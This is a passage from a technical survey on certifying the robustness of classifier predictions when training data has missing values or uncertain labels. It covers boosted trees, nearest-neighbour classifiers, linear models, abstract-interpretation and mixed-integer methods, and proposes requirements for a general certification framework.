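Short sequences of one-split trees are manageable. A table with 18 features in five bins each has 72 candidate splits, which gives 373,248 possible sequences of three trees, and a program can discard many of them early. Intervals also stay fairly tight over so few rounds. In the one-leaf example with a step of 0.1, the interval is 0.066 wide after three rounds, while the true range is 0.054 wide. But practical models use many more rounds, and Lin and colleagues use 100 by default.

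For one-split trees with binary features and the squared loss, an exact method exists for any number of rounds, though it is far too slow for most tables. The score of a row is then a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature that equals 1. To compute every gain in every round, the learner needs only three kinds of number from the table:

- for each feature, how many rows have the value 1,
- for each feature, the sum of those rows' labels,
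- for each pair of features, how many rows have the value 1 for both.

In the ten-row example, changing the missing value from 0 to 1 raises the number of rows with A = 1 from 3 to 4, their label sum from 1 to 2, and the number of rows with A = B = 1 from 2 to 3. The table affects the model only through these numbers. A program can therefore go through the rows one at a time to list every combination of these numbers that a filling can produce, then run the boosting once for each combination.

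With d features there are d(d + 3)/2 such numbers. Eight features give 44, so the list can grow roughly as n^44. The counting algorithm that Bian and colleagues left out of their experiments has the same weakness. The summary is still useful for finding counterexamples, since a program can update it after changing a cell and rerun the boosting without rereading the table. The summary doesn't work for the log loss, whose derivatives are not linear in the scores.

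Another approach is to use the incomplete rows only in the last round. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier system, DeltaBoost, that trains each round's tree on a separate subset of the rows to make deletion easier. If an analyst puts all the incomplete rows in the last subset, every tree except the last is the same in every world. The score of t before the last round is then known, and only the last tree remains to be certified. If that tree cannot move the score of t past zero, t is robust. However, the incomplete rows have little influence on such a model, and Lin and colleagues warn that training on separate subsets may reduce its accuracy.

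### Fixed and random splits

Choosing the splits without looking at the data keeps the number of possible sequences from exploding. Researchers in differential privacy already train boosted trees this way, because each comparison of splits on the data weakens the privacy guarantee. Maddock, Cormode and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Boosted Decision Trees with Differential Privacy*, call such trees "totally random". In *S-BDT*, Peinemann, Kirschte and colleagues (2023) draw each feature at random and each threshold from a range set in advance.

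Choosing splits at random can reduce accuracy only slightly. Peinemann and colleagues compared random splits with the usual best splits in models without privacy noise. Random splits lowered the AUC by 0.008 on the Adult income data and by 0.004 on a spam email dataset. In predicting the age of abalone, they raised the root-mean-square error by 0.07, compared with total errors of about 2.6 to 2.9 for the private models. Random splits probably do little harm in boosting because later trees can correct what earlier ones missed.

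Still, even with fixed splits, boosting is much less tractable than a forest. The linear-time test for forests with binary features and two labels relies on monotone counts, which make one filling the worst case for every tree. Boosting violates that property, as an example with three rows shows.

| Row | A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | NULL | 1 | +1 |

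Suppose the first tree always splits on A and the second on B, with a step of 0.5 and t = (1, 1). If row 3 has A = 1, it shares a leaf with row 1, so both get a score of 0.5 and have a residual of 0.5. The second tree then adds 0.25 to t's score, bringing it to 0.75. If row 3 has A = 0, it shares a leaf with row 2, their labels cancel, and row 3's residual stays at 1. Row 1 still has a residual of 0.5, so the second tree adds 0.375 to t's score, bringing it to 0.875. The score of t is higher when row 3, a "+" row, differs from t on A, because the second tree then fits larger residuals.

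Without a known worst filling, a program can search for one by optimisation. For the squared loss, it would need a 0-or-1 variable for each value that a gap may take, a score for each row in each round, and a value for each leaf. The main constraint is that each leaf's value, multiplied by its number of rows plus λ, equals the sum of those rows' residuals. The solver then finds the lowest and highest final scores of t. If both have the same sign, t is robust. If the solver runs out of time, it still gives valid outer bounds on these scores, so the result remains sound.

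The constraint multiplies unknowns together, which makes the problem harder than the integer programs for trained forests. A table with 1,000 rows and a model with 100 boosting rounds would need 100,000 row scores. Nobody appears to have built such a certificate for boosted trees.

Unless P equals NP, no method can be both exact and fast in all cases, because the hardness proof for fixed-structure forests can be adapted to boosting. In that proof, each clause of a 3-SAT formula becomes a tree, and the incomplete row leaves t's leaf exactly when its values satisfy the clause. With labels of +1 and −1, the mean label in the leaf is then 1/3 if the clause is violated and 0 if it is satisfied. Suppose there are m trees, all scores start at −η/6, and the step η is small enough (for example, 1/(100m²)) that earlier trees hardly change the residuals. Each violated clause then adds about η/3 to the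 score of t, so the final score is negative if and only if no clause is violated. Some filling therefore changes the prediction from "+" to "−" exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

An analyst who wants ordinary greedy splits and can accept a different model can also partition the table, train a boosted model on each part, and combine their predictions by vote.

### Influence estimates

Related research estimates how much each training row affects a given prediction. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) compares eight such methods on 22 datasets and four boosting libraries. Six of the eight assume that removing rows leaves every split unchanged.

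One of these, LeafRefit, removes a row and recomputes all the leaf values while keeping the tree structures fixed. Another, LeafInfluence, estimates the same effect with derivatives. Both must account for what Brophy and colleagues call the "cascade effect". Removing a row changes the scores of the rows that share its leaf, which changes every leaf those rows reach in the next tree, and so on. For T trees and n rows, LeafInfluence takes on the order of Tn² steps to estimate the effect of one row on one prediction. In the experiments, it was slower than retraining the model from scratch.

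Brophy and colleagues' own method, BoostIn, ignores the cascade of changes from earlier trees to later ones. It counts a row's effect only in trees where the row shares a leaf with t, so it needs only about T steps per row. It was over 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence and matched or beat it in most of the tests.

The experiments also show why these estimates can't serve as certificates. When Brophy and colleagues removed a single row and retrained fully, the structure of the trees often changed, with a visible jump in the error on the test point. The effects of separate removals were also not additive. On average, removing the two rows that retraining ranked as most influential did less damage than removing only the top one. A small estimated influence for each incomplete row therefore doesn't rule out a large effect when several missing values are filled in differently.

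The estimates could still guide a search for a filling that changes the prediction. To estimate the effect of changing a row's label, Brophy and colleagues subtract the influence of the altered row from that of the original. The same subtraction would work for a row with a different value in a missing cell. A program could rank the missing cells this way, fill the highest-ranked ones, and fully retrain the model. If the predicted label of t then changes, t is not robust, even if the estimates were rough.

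### Noise-tolerant boosting

Some researchers change the learner so that bad data does less harm on average. In *ITBoost*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that boosting concentrates on rows with large errors, which may be difficult cases or may have the wrong label. Their method records whether each row's residual was positive or negative in every round so far, then measures how well this sequence compresses. A row with an erratic sequence, which compresses poorly, gets less weight in the next tree.

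Su and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. On one, they also added wrong labels or noisy features, and their method stayed more accurate than the standard boosting libraries as the noise increased. Their theoretical results concern the average error and assume that mislabelled rows have more erratic histories than correctly labelled ones. The results exclude systematic and adversarial noise, which can produce regular histories. Possible worlds include systematic and adversarial fillings, so these results don't establish whether a particular prediction is robust.

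The weighting would also make a certificate harder to compute. A row's weight depends on its whole history and on the most and least erratic histories in the table, so filling in a single missing cell can change every row's weight.

### Proofs that training was done correctly

In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) present what they call a certification algorithm for XGBoost. It certifies how a model was trained, not whether its predictions are robust to incomplete training data. With it, a company can convince a customer that its model came from running XGBoost on a certain dataset, without revealing the model or the data. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to each, which fixes them without disclosing them. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the customer that the committed model is exactly what the training algorithm produces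 from the committed data, and reveals nothing else.

The main check in the proof doesn't repeat the training. Because the finished trees are available, the algorithm can send every row through them and compute every intermediate score. It can then check separately for each tree that each leaf value matches the formula and each split has the highest gain. The learner uses fixed-point numbers because ordinary floating-point results can vary between machines. Using fixed-point numbers changed the accuracy by at most one percentage point. Over a fast local network, a proof for 100 trees of depth five took 19 minutes on a breast-cancer dataset of 569 rows and 53 minutes on a much larger forest-cover dataset.

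Such a proof covers one complete dataset. A bank could fill the gaps in its table so that a certain applicant is rejected, commit to the result, train on it honestly, and obtain a valid proof. The applicant would learn that the training followed the rules, but not whether filling the gaps differently would have changed the decision. A robustness certificate could complement the proof, since the certificate holds only for a particular learning algorithm and the proof can show that the bank used it.

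The conditions that Melissaris and colleagues check could also help to state the robustness question precisely. A solver would treat both the missing cells and the trees as unknowns and search for values that satisfy all the conditions and give t a different label. Any solution would be a world that changes the prediction, and if the solver proved that none exists, t would be robust. This certificate would be exact, and it would cover greedy splits and any number of rounds. However, the solver would have to search over all fillings and all the models they lead to, whereas the proof of training checks a single pair of dataset and model.

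## What a general framework would need

Nobody appears to have built the general framework that Bian and colleagues proposed. Exact certificates exist for nearest-neighbour classifiers and some linear models, and comparing them with the Naive Bayes test shows what makes exact certification fast. Other methods cover more kinds of learner but are less precise or slower.

### Nearest neighbours

A K-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training table, finds the K rows most similar to t, and predicts their most common label. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) examines when the classifier's prediction is the same in every possible world. It represents each incomplete row by a list of candidate rows, one for each way of filling its gaps.

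A missing cell affects the prediction only through the distance between its row and t, which makes the check simple when there are two labels. To check whether "−" can win, the program places every "−" row as close to t as its candidates allow and every "+" row as far away as possible. If "−" loses in this world, it loses in all of them, because moving a "−" row closer or a "+" row further away never reduces the lead of "−". For n rows with at most M candidates each, finding the extreme distances takes on the order of nM steps. With Euclidean distance, the program can choose the nearest or farthest value for each missing cell separately, so it doesn't need to list the candidates.

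The same check can go wrong with three labels. Suppose K = 7, three A rows lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, and four B rows lie at 4, 5, 6 and 7. Two C rows have missing values, and each could lie at either 4.5 or 20. If both C rows are far away, B wins by four votes to three. If both are close, they displace two B rows, and A wins with three votes against two each for B and C. But A loses in its own extreme world, which puts both C rows far away, and C loses in its own too. The check would therefore certify B, although A can win.

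For three or more labels, Karlaš and colleagues count the worlds that lead to each label. Their algorithm, SortScan, sorts all the candidates by distance from t and works from the farthest to the nearest. With K = 1, it counts the worlds in which each candidate is the nearest row to t. To get that count, it takes the number of candidates in each other row that are farther from t and multiplies these numbers together. The table follows their example of three rows with two candidates each, which gives eight worlds.

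| Candidate, farthest first | Farther candidates in the other rows | Worlds in which it is nearest | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, first value | 0 and 0 | 0 | "+" |
| Row 2, first value | 1 and 0 | 0 | "+" |
| Row 2, second value | 1 and 0 | 0 | "+" |
| Row 3, first value | 1 and 2 | 2 | "−" |
| Row 1, second value | 2 and 1 | 2 | "+" |
| Row 3, second value | 2 and 2 | 4 | "−" |

The classifier predicts "−" in six worlds and "+" in two. For larger K, the program counts the worlds in which each candidate is the K-th nearest row. It goes through the other rows one at a time. Each row either takes one of its nearer candidates and adds a vote for its label, or takes one of its farther candidates and adds none. For a fixed K and a fixed number of labels, the running time is on the order of nM(log(nM) + K² log n).

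Counting is much harder for Naive Bayes, where Bian and colleagues conjecture that the problem is #P-hard. This is because the program must store more information about the rows it has already processed. For nearest neighbours, it needs only the number of nearer rows with each label, which is at most K. For Naive Bayes, it needs a separate count for every feature, because the support multiplies all of them.

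### Using the counts to clean data

Karlaš and colleagues use these counts in CPClean, a method for deciding which incomplete rows a person should complete first. CPClean treats all worlds as equally likely and measures how evenly they are split between predicted labels for each validation point. At each step, a person completes the row expected to reduce this disagreement the most, until every validation point is certifiably robust. The validation points need no labels, because CPClean only checks whether the predictions agree across worlds.

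The researchers tested CPClean with K = 3 and 1,000 validation points on four datasets. One, on baby products, had real gaps, which they filled by searching the web. In the other three, they blanked out 20 per cent of the values, more often in important features. They simulated the person cleaning the data by choosing the candidate closest to the true row. The table compares the results with ordinary imputation, which fills gaps with column averages and the most frequent categories. "Gap closed" is the share of the accuracy lost through ordinary imputation that CPClean recovered.

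| Dataset | Accuracy with ordinary imputation | Accuracy with true values | Incomplete rows cleaned before stopping | Gap closed | Gap closed after cleaning 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products | 0.589 | 0.668 | 64% | 99% | 72% |
| Supreme | 0.877 | 0.968 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank | 0.558 | 0.643 | 93% | 102% | 52% |
| Puma | 0.747 | 0.794 | 63% | 102% | 40% |

The stopping rule saved 85 per cent of the cleaning on one dataset but only 7 per cent on another. On the bank data, predictions for some validation points could still change until almost every row was complete, yet cleaning a fifth of the rows recovered about half the lost accuracy. The counts can therefore guide cleaning even when few predictions can be certified. When CPClean stops, its guarantee covers only the validation points, so the prediction for a new test point may still depend on the remaining missing values.

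### Linear models

Linear regression has an exact certificate against wrong labels. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* uses the fact that, with known features, the score of t is a weighted sum of the training labels:

score of t = z_1 y_1 + z_2 y_2 + … + z_n y_n

The weights z_i depend on the features and on t, but not on the labels. For classification, the labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of the score gives the prediction. If up to k labels may be wrong, the program finds the k flips that move the score furthest towards the other label. The result is exact because the effects of the flips on the score add up.

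Suppose the terms z_i y_i are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and −0.10, so the score is 0.80. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term. Flipping the first label lowers the score to 0.20, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −0.30. The prediction therefore withstands any one wrong label, but not every pair of wrong labels.

On real data, many predictions were fragile. With 1 per cent of the training labels in doubt, 61.3 per cent of predictions were robust for mortgage approvals, 50.7 per cent for income, and 84.4 per cent for telling handwritten ones from sevens. With 5 per cent in doubt, the shares fell to 0.4, 1.7 and 13.1 per cent. The method is exact, so loose bounds cannot explain these low rates.

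The same idea works for boosted trees with the squared loss if the splits are chosen without looking at the labels. Each leaf value is then an average of residuals, possibly shrunk by a penalty, and each residual is a label minus earlier leaf values. The final score of t is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the labels. Take the earlier three-row boosting example, with fixed splits on A and then B, and let A = 0 in row 3. The score of t is

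0.625 y_1 − 0.0625 y_2 + 0.1875 y_3

With labels of +1, −1 and +1, this gives 0.875, as before. Flipping the first label lowers the result to −0.375, while flipping either of the others leaves it positive. A program can compute all the weights by working backwards through the rounds, in about the time training takes to update the scores. No published certificate appears to use this.

Missing features are harder, for linear models as well as boosted trees, because they change the weights themselves. Zhen, Aryal and colleagues (2024), in *Certain and Approximately Certain Models for Statistical Learning*, study missing features under the stricter standard of certain models, where a single model must minimise the training error in every world. For linear regression, they fit a model to the complete columns only and compute its error on each row. A certain model exists exactly when two conditions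 hold:

- the model has zero error on every row with a gap,
- for each incomplete column, the known values multiplied by their rows' errors add up to zero.

The incomplete columns then cannot improve the fit, whatever their missing values are. Noisy data will rarely meet the first condition.

Zhen and colleagues also treat support vector machines, which separate two labels by a boundary that depends only on the rows nearest to it or on the wrong side of it. Apart from a borderline case, a certain model exists exactly when no incomplete row is one of these rows in any world. Their linear version lets a missing cell take any real value, so the boundary must also give zero weight to every incomplete column. Checking either kind of model takes about as long as training it.

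For curved boundaries based on the RBF kernel, one approach calculates a range for each gap and uses it to find a lower bound on how safely each incomplete row lies on its own side. The bound finds the worst contribution of each stored row separately, then adds them up. It is sound but not exact, because a missing value that is worst for one contribution may be harmless for another.

An approximately certain model meets a looser standard, which allows a small excess of training error in each world. This may be enough for someone who wants one accurate model, but it does not certify predictions, because two models with almost equal training errors can still assign different labels to t.

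### One worst filling

Exact certification is fast for Naive Bayes and for nearest neighbours with two labels for the same reason. The margin is the score of the label under test minus the score of a rival label. In both methods, each missing entry has an allowed value that minimises the margin, whatever values the other missing entries take. Filling in every missing entry with that value therefore gives the smallest margin across all possible completions of the data.

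The proof is to start from any world and replace its filled-in values with the worst ones, one gap at a time. No replacement can raise the margin, so the final world's margin is no larger than the original's. The label under test therefore wins in every world if it wins in the worst world for each rival. Any worst world where it fails to win is a counterexample.

In Naive Bayes, the worst value for a gap differs from t's value in rows of the label under test and matches it in rows of the rival label. For nearest neighbours, the worst value is the one farthest from t or nearest to it. A third label breaks the condition for nearest neighbours, because its rows can displace rows of either competing label. Single trees with a fixed structure satisfy the condition, and so do fixed-structure forests with two labels and binary features. The certificate against label errors in linear regression needs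 more than this condition, because a limit on the number of errors links the unknowns. It works because the effects of the errors are also additive.

Greedy trees violate the condition even with one split. In the larger version of the earlier table with features A and B, changing one of the four missing values from 1 to 0 switches the prediction from "−" to "+" when the other three are 1, but from "+" to "−" when the other three are 0. The worst value for each missing entry therefore depends on the values of the others.

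### Tracking all the models at once

When no single filling is worst, a program can try to describe all the trained models together. *Learning from Uncertain Data* presents Zorro, which does this for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Zorro writes each uncertain value as a centre plus a multiple of an unknown. For example, an income between 20,000 and 30,000 becomes 25,000 + 5,000ε, where ε lies between −1 and 1. Every quantity calculated from this income contains the same ε, so two effects of the same missing value can cancel, as in the formulas for the one-leaf boosting example. A set of values written this way is called a zonotope.

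Training also multiplies unknowns by each other, and the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Zorro replaces the products with new unknowns and merges these into simpler shapes that contain them. Without care, the error this adds can accumulate at every step until the range is too wide to be useful. Zorro avoids this by solving equations for a set of models that another training step would leave unchanged. This set contains the best ridge model for every possible dataset.

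The Zorro experiments used data on fuel consumption and insurance charges, and counted a prediction as robust if its range was narrow enough. With uncertain labels, Zorro consistently certified more predictions than the interval method from *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*. In some cases with higher uncertainty, Zorro still certified every prediction while the interval method failed on most of the data. Zorro can also handle uncertain features, but its bounds are then looser because more unknowns are multiplied together.

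Trees would need more than a linear expression for each uncertain value. A missing yes-or-no answer, which must be 0 or 1, becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε with ε between −1 and 1, which also allows values such as 0.3. A split sends a row to one side or the other, and one linear expression cannot represent both outcomes exactly, so the program would have to track them separately. It would also have to divide by uncertain row counts to compute leaf values.

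*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks and other models trained by gradient descent. At every training step, it computes bounds on each row's gradient, combines these into bounds on the average gradient, and updates the bounds on the parameters. The final bounds contain every model that the permitted changes could produce. The method covers removed rows, replaced rows, and small changes to a limited number of rows. For replaced rows, the learner must clip its gradients, since an arbitrary new row could otherwise have an unlimited effect.

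The version that needs the least computation stores a separate interval for each parameter, so it does not record how the parameters vary together. Suppose the gradients of a four-row batch for two parameters are (4, 1), (3, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 4), and one row may be removed. Removing the last row raises the average for the first parameter to 3, and removing the first row raises the average for the second parameter to 3. The intervals therefore allow both averages to be 3, although no single removal produces this. Sosnin and colleagues also describe more precise versions, based on polytopes and on integer constraints, which require solving optimisation problems.

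The version for small changes would cover missing cells if each missing cell could take any allowed value and each known cell stayed fixed. But the method needs a fixed list of parameters, which greedy trees don't have.

### Solving for the worst world

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* puts the data changes, every training step and the final predictions into one optimisation problem, which avoids approximate bounds. The constraints require each set of parameters to follow from the previous one by the learner's update rule. A solver then searches for the permitted change that does the most damage.

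Any solution the solver finds is a real attack, and the solver also maintains a bound that no attack can exceed. When the best attack found reaches that bound, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the bound is still a sound certificate. To find strong attacks sooner, an additional search swaps a few of the altered labels for unaltered ones and retrains the model on each variation.

They tested only models with a single linear layer, on training sets of 80 to 320 rows. On a set of 100 points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver proved its answer optimal within an hour only when five or fewer labels could be wrong. But existing approximate methods, including Abstract Gradient Training, certified nothing in any of these tests, which the researchers attribute to the small datasets.

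A boosted ensemble would be a much larger problem. The Iris test required 320 row scores, from four training passes over 80 rows. We estimated earlier that 100 rounds of boosting on 1,000 rows would require 100,000 row scores.

### Sampling worlds

Sampling works with any learner but gives only a weak guarantee. If 3 per cent of worlds gave t a different label, 100 randomly sampled worlds would still all agree with probability 0.97^100, or just under 5 per cent. One hundred agreeing samples show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 3 per cent of worlds disagree. Lowering that bound to one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million samples, or 35 days if each model trains in a second.

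The same 100 models can classify every test point, but the guarantee weakens if it has to hold for all the test points at once. For 1,000 test points, the limit rises from about 3 per cent to 9.4 per cent.

Random worlds also tend to resemble one another. If 100 gaps have five candidate values each, about 20 gaps match t in a typical world, and at least 50 match in fewer than one world in ten billion. The Naive Bayes test has to consider worlds where every gap in rows with one label matches t and every gap in rows with another label differs from t. A random sample will almost never contain such a world. However, if two sampled worlds give different predictions for t, then t is not robust.

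### Six requirements

The successes and failures of these methods suggest what a general framework would need.

1. A language for uncertainty has to cover cells, labels and whole rows, with limits on how many may change and links between them. The lists used by Karlaš and colleagues can express a link within a row, such as a postcode that must match a city, but not one between rows. The choice of limits can decide the result. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, no income prediction was robust when any 12 per cent of the labels could be wrong. When only white people's positive labels could be wrong, over 60 per cent were.

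2. The description of the learner must include every step that uses the data, as well as its random choices and its rule for ties. Nearest-neighbour software often chooses K by testing several values on the training table. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* shows that a fake row far from t can change the best K from 3 to 5, and with it the prediction. For trees, the same applies to choosing the depth, the number of rounds or the bin boundaries.

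3. The representation of the possible datasets has to be compact and must keep track of unknowns that several quantities share. For trees, it must also record which splits the learner has chosen.

4. The final test should bound the difference between two labels' scores. Suppose the scores are 0.6 + 0.2ε and 0.5 + 0.2ε. Their separate ranges, 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.7, overlap, but the first score is always higher by 0.1. Naive Bayes can use separate ranges without loss only because no gap affects two labels.

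5. Each method needs a statement of whether it is sound or exact, how its running time grows, and what remains valid if it stops early.

6. When certification fails, the program should search for a world that changes the prediction. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* does this for removed rows. It first tries a quick certificate, then rules out removals that cannot matter and tests the rest. On CIFAR-10 images, with up to 150 fake rows, it decided every test case, while two earlier methods that could only certify decided 36 and 10 per cent.

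The table compares the methods on the requirements where they differ most. "Not built" means the approach could apply in principle, but nobody appears to have implemented it.

| Method | What may vary | Keeps shared unknowns | Guarantee | Finds counterexamples | Naive Bayes | Random forests | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worst filling | Cells | Yes | Exact | Yes | Yes | Only with fixed splits, binary features and two labels | No |
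| Following possible splits, as in Antidote | Rows and labels; cells not built | Partly | Sound | No | Does not apply | One tree at a time, then a count of votes | Not built; feasible for a few rounds |
| Partitioned training | Cells, labels and rows | Between parts | Sound | No | Certifies a different model | Certifies a different model | Certifies a different model |
| Zonotopes | Cells and labels | Mostly | Sound | No | Not built | Not built | Not built |
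| Abstract Gradient Training | Cells, labels and rows | Not with intervals | Sound | No | No | No | No |
| Mixed-integer program | Cells, labels and rows | Yes | Exact if the solver finishes, otherwise sound | Yes | Not built, and unnecessary | Not built | Not built |
| Sampling | Anything that a program can sample | Yes | Statistical | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method in the table gives a sound certificate for ordinary boosted trees with many rounds. A program that combined methods might work for small cases. It would follow every split that could be chosen, as Antidote does, and store the scores along each branch as formulas in the shared unknowns. If the branches gave different predictions for t, it would search for a way to fill in the missing data that produces each prediction.

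The earlier ten-row boosting example, with one missing value z, shows how this would go. After the first split, the mean label in t's leaf is m = (1 + z)/(3 + z), which lies between 1/3 and 1/2. In the second round, either A or B can win, so the program follows both:

- If A wins again, the final score of t is 0.75m, which lies between 0.25 and 0.375.
- If B wins, t shares its second leaf with a single "−" row, whose residual is −1 − 0.5m. The final score is 0.5m + 0.5(−1 − 0.5m), or 0.25m − 0.5, which lies between −0.417 and −0.375.

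The branches predict different labels, so the program cannot certify t. It then retrains with z = 1 and z = 0, gets "+" and "−", and reports that t is not robust. In a larger table, the program might keep a branch that no world follows. The search would then find no two worlds that give t different labels, and the program would have to report t as undecided.

### Whether agreement in every world is too strict

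This test may be too strict, because a single implausible way of filling in the missing values can make a prediction non-robust. An analyst may not care that a customer would get a different label if everyone with an unknown income were a millionaire. When many values are missing, the test may reject almost every prediction.

The counts from SortScan give a graded answer, such as "−" in six worlds out of eight. The same scan can also weight the worlds by probability. In the three-row example, the prediction is "+" only if row 1 takes its nearer value and row 3 takes its farther one. If both values of each row are equally likely, the probability of "+" is 0.25. If row 1 has only a 10 per cent chance of taking its nearer value, the probability falls to 0.05.

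Sampling can estimate these probabilities for forests and boosted trees. If an analyst trains a model on each of 1,000 random worlds, the share of models that predict "+" will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true share. For complex learners, estimating this share is therefore much easier than certifying that every world leads to the same prediction.

The probabilities are hard to choose. If people with high incomes tend to leave the income cell empty, neither the known incomes nor the assumption that every value is equally likely is a good guide to the missing ones. A weighted count depends on a model of the missing values, just as imputation does, and one reason to require agreement in every world was to avoid that dependence.

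Another option is to keep the strict test but exclude implausible values. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* gives the example of heights on dating profiles, where a man's true height has a 95 per cent chance of lying between 1.26 inches below and 2.26 inches above the height he reports. But if a table has 100 such cells with independent errors, the chance that all the true values lie within their ranges is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, each range would need to have about a 99.95 per cent chance of including the true value.
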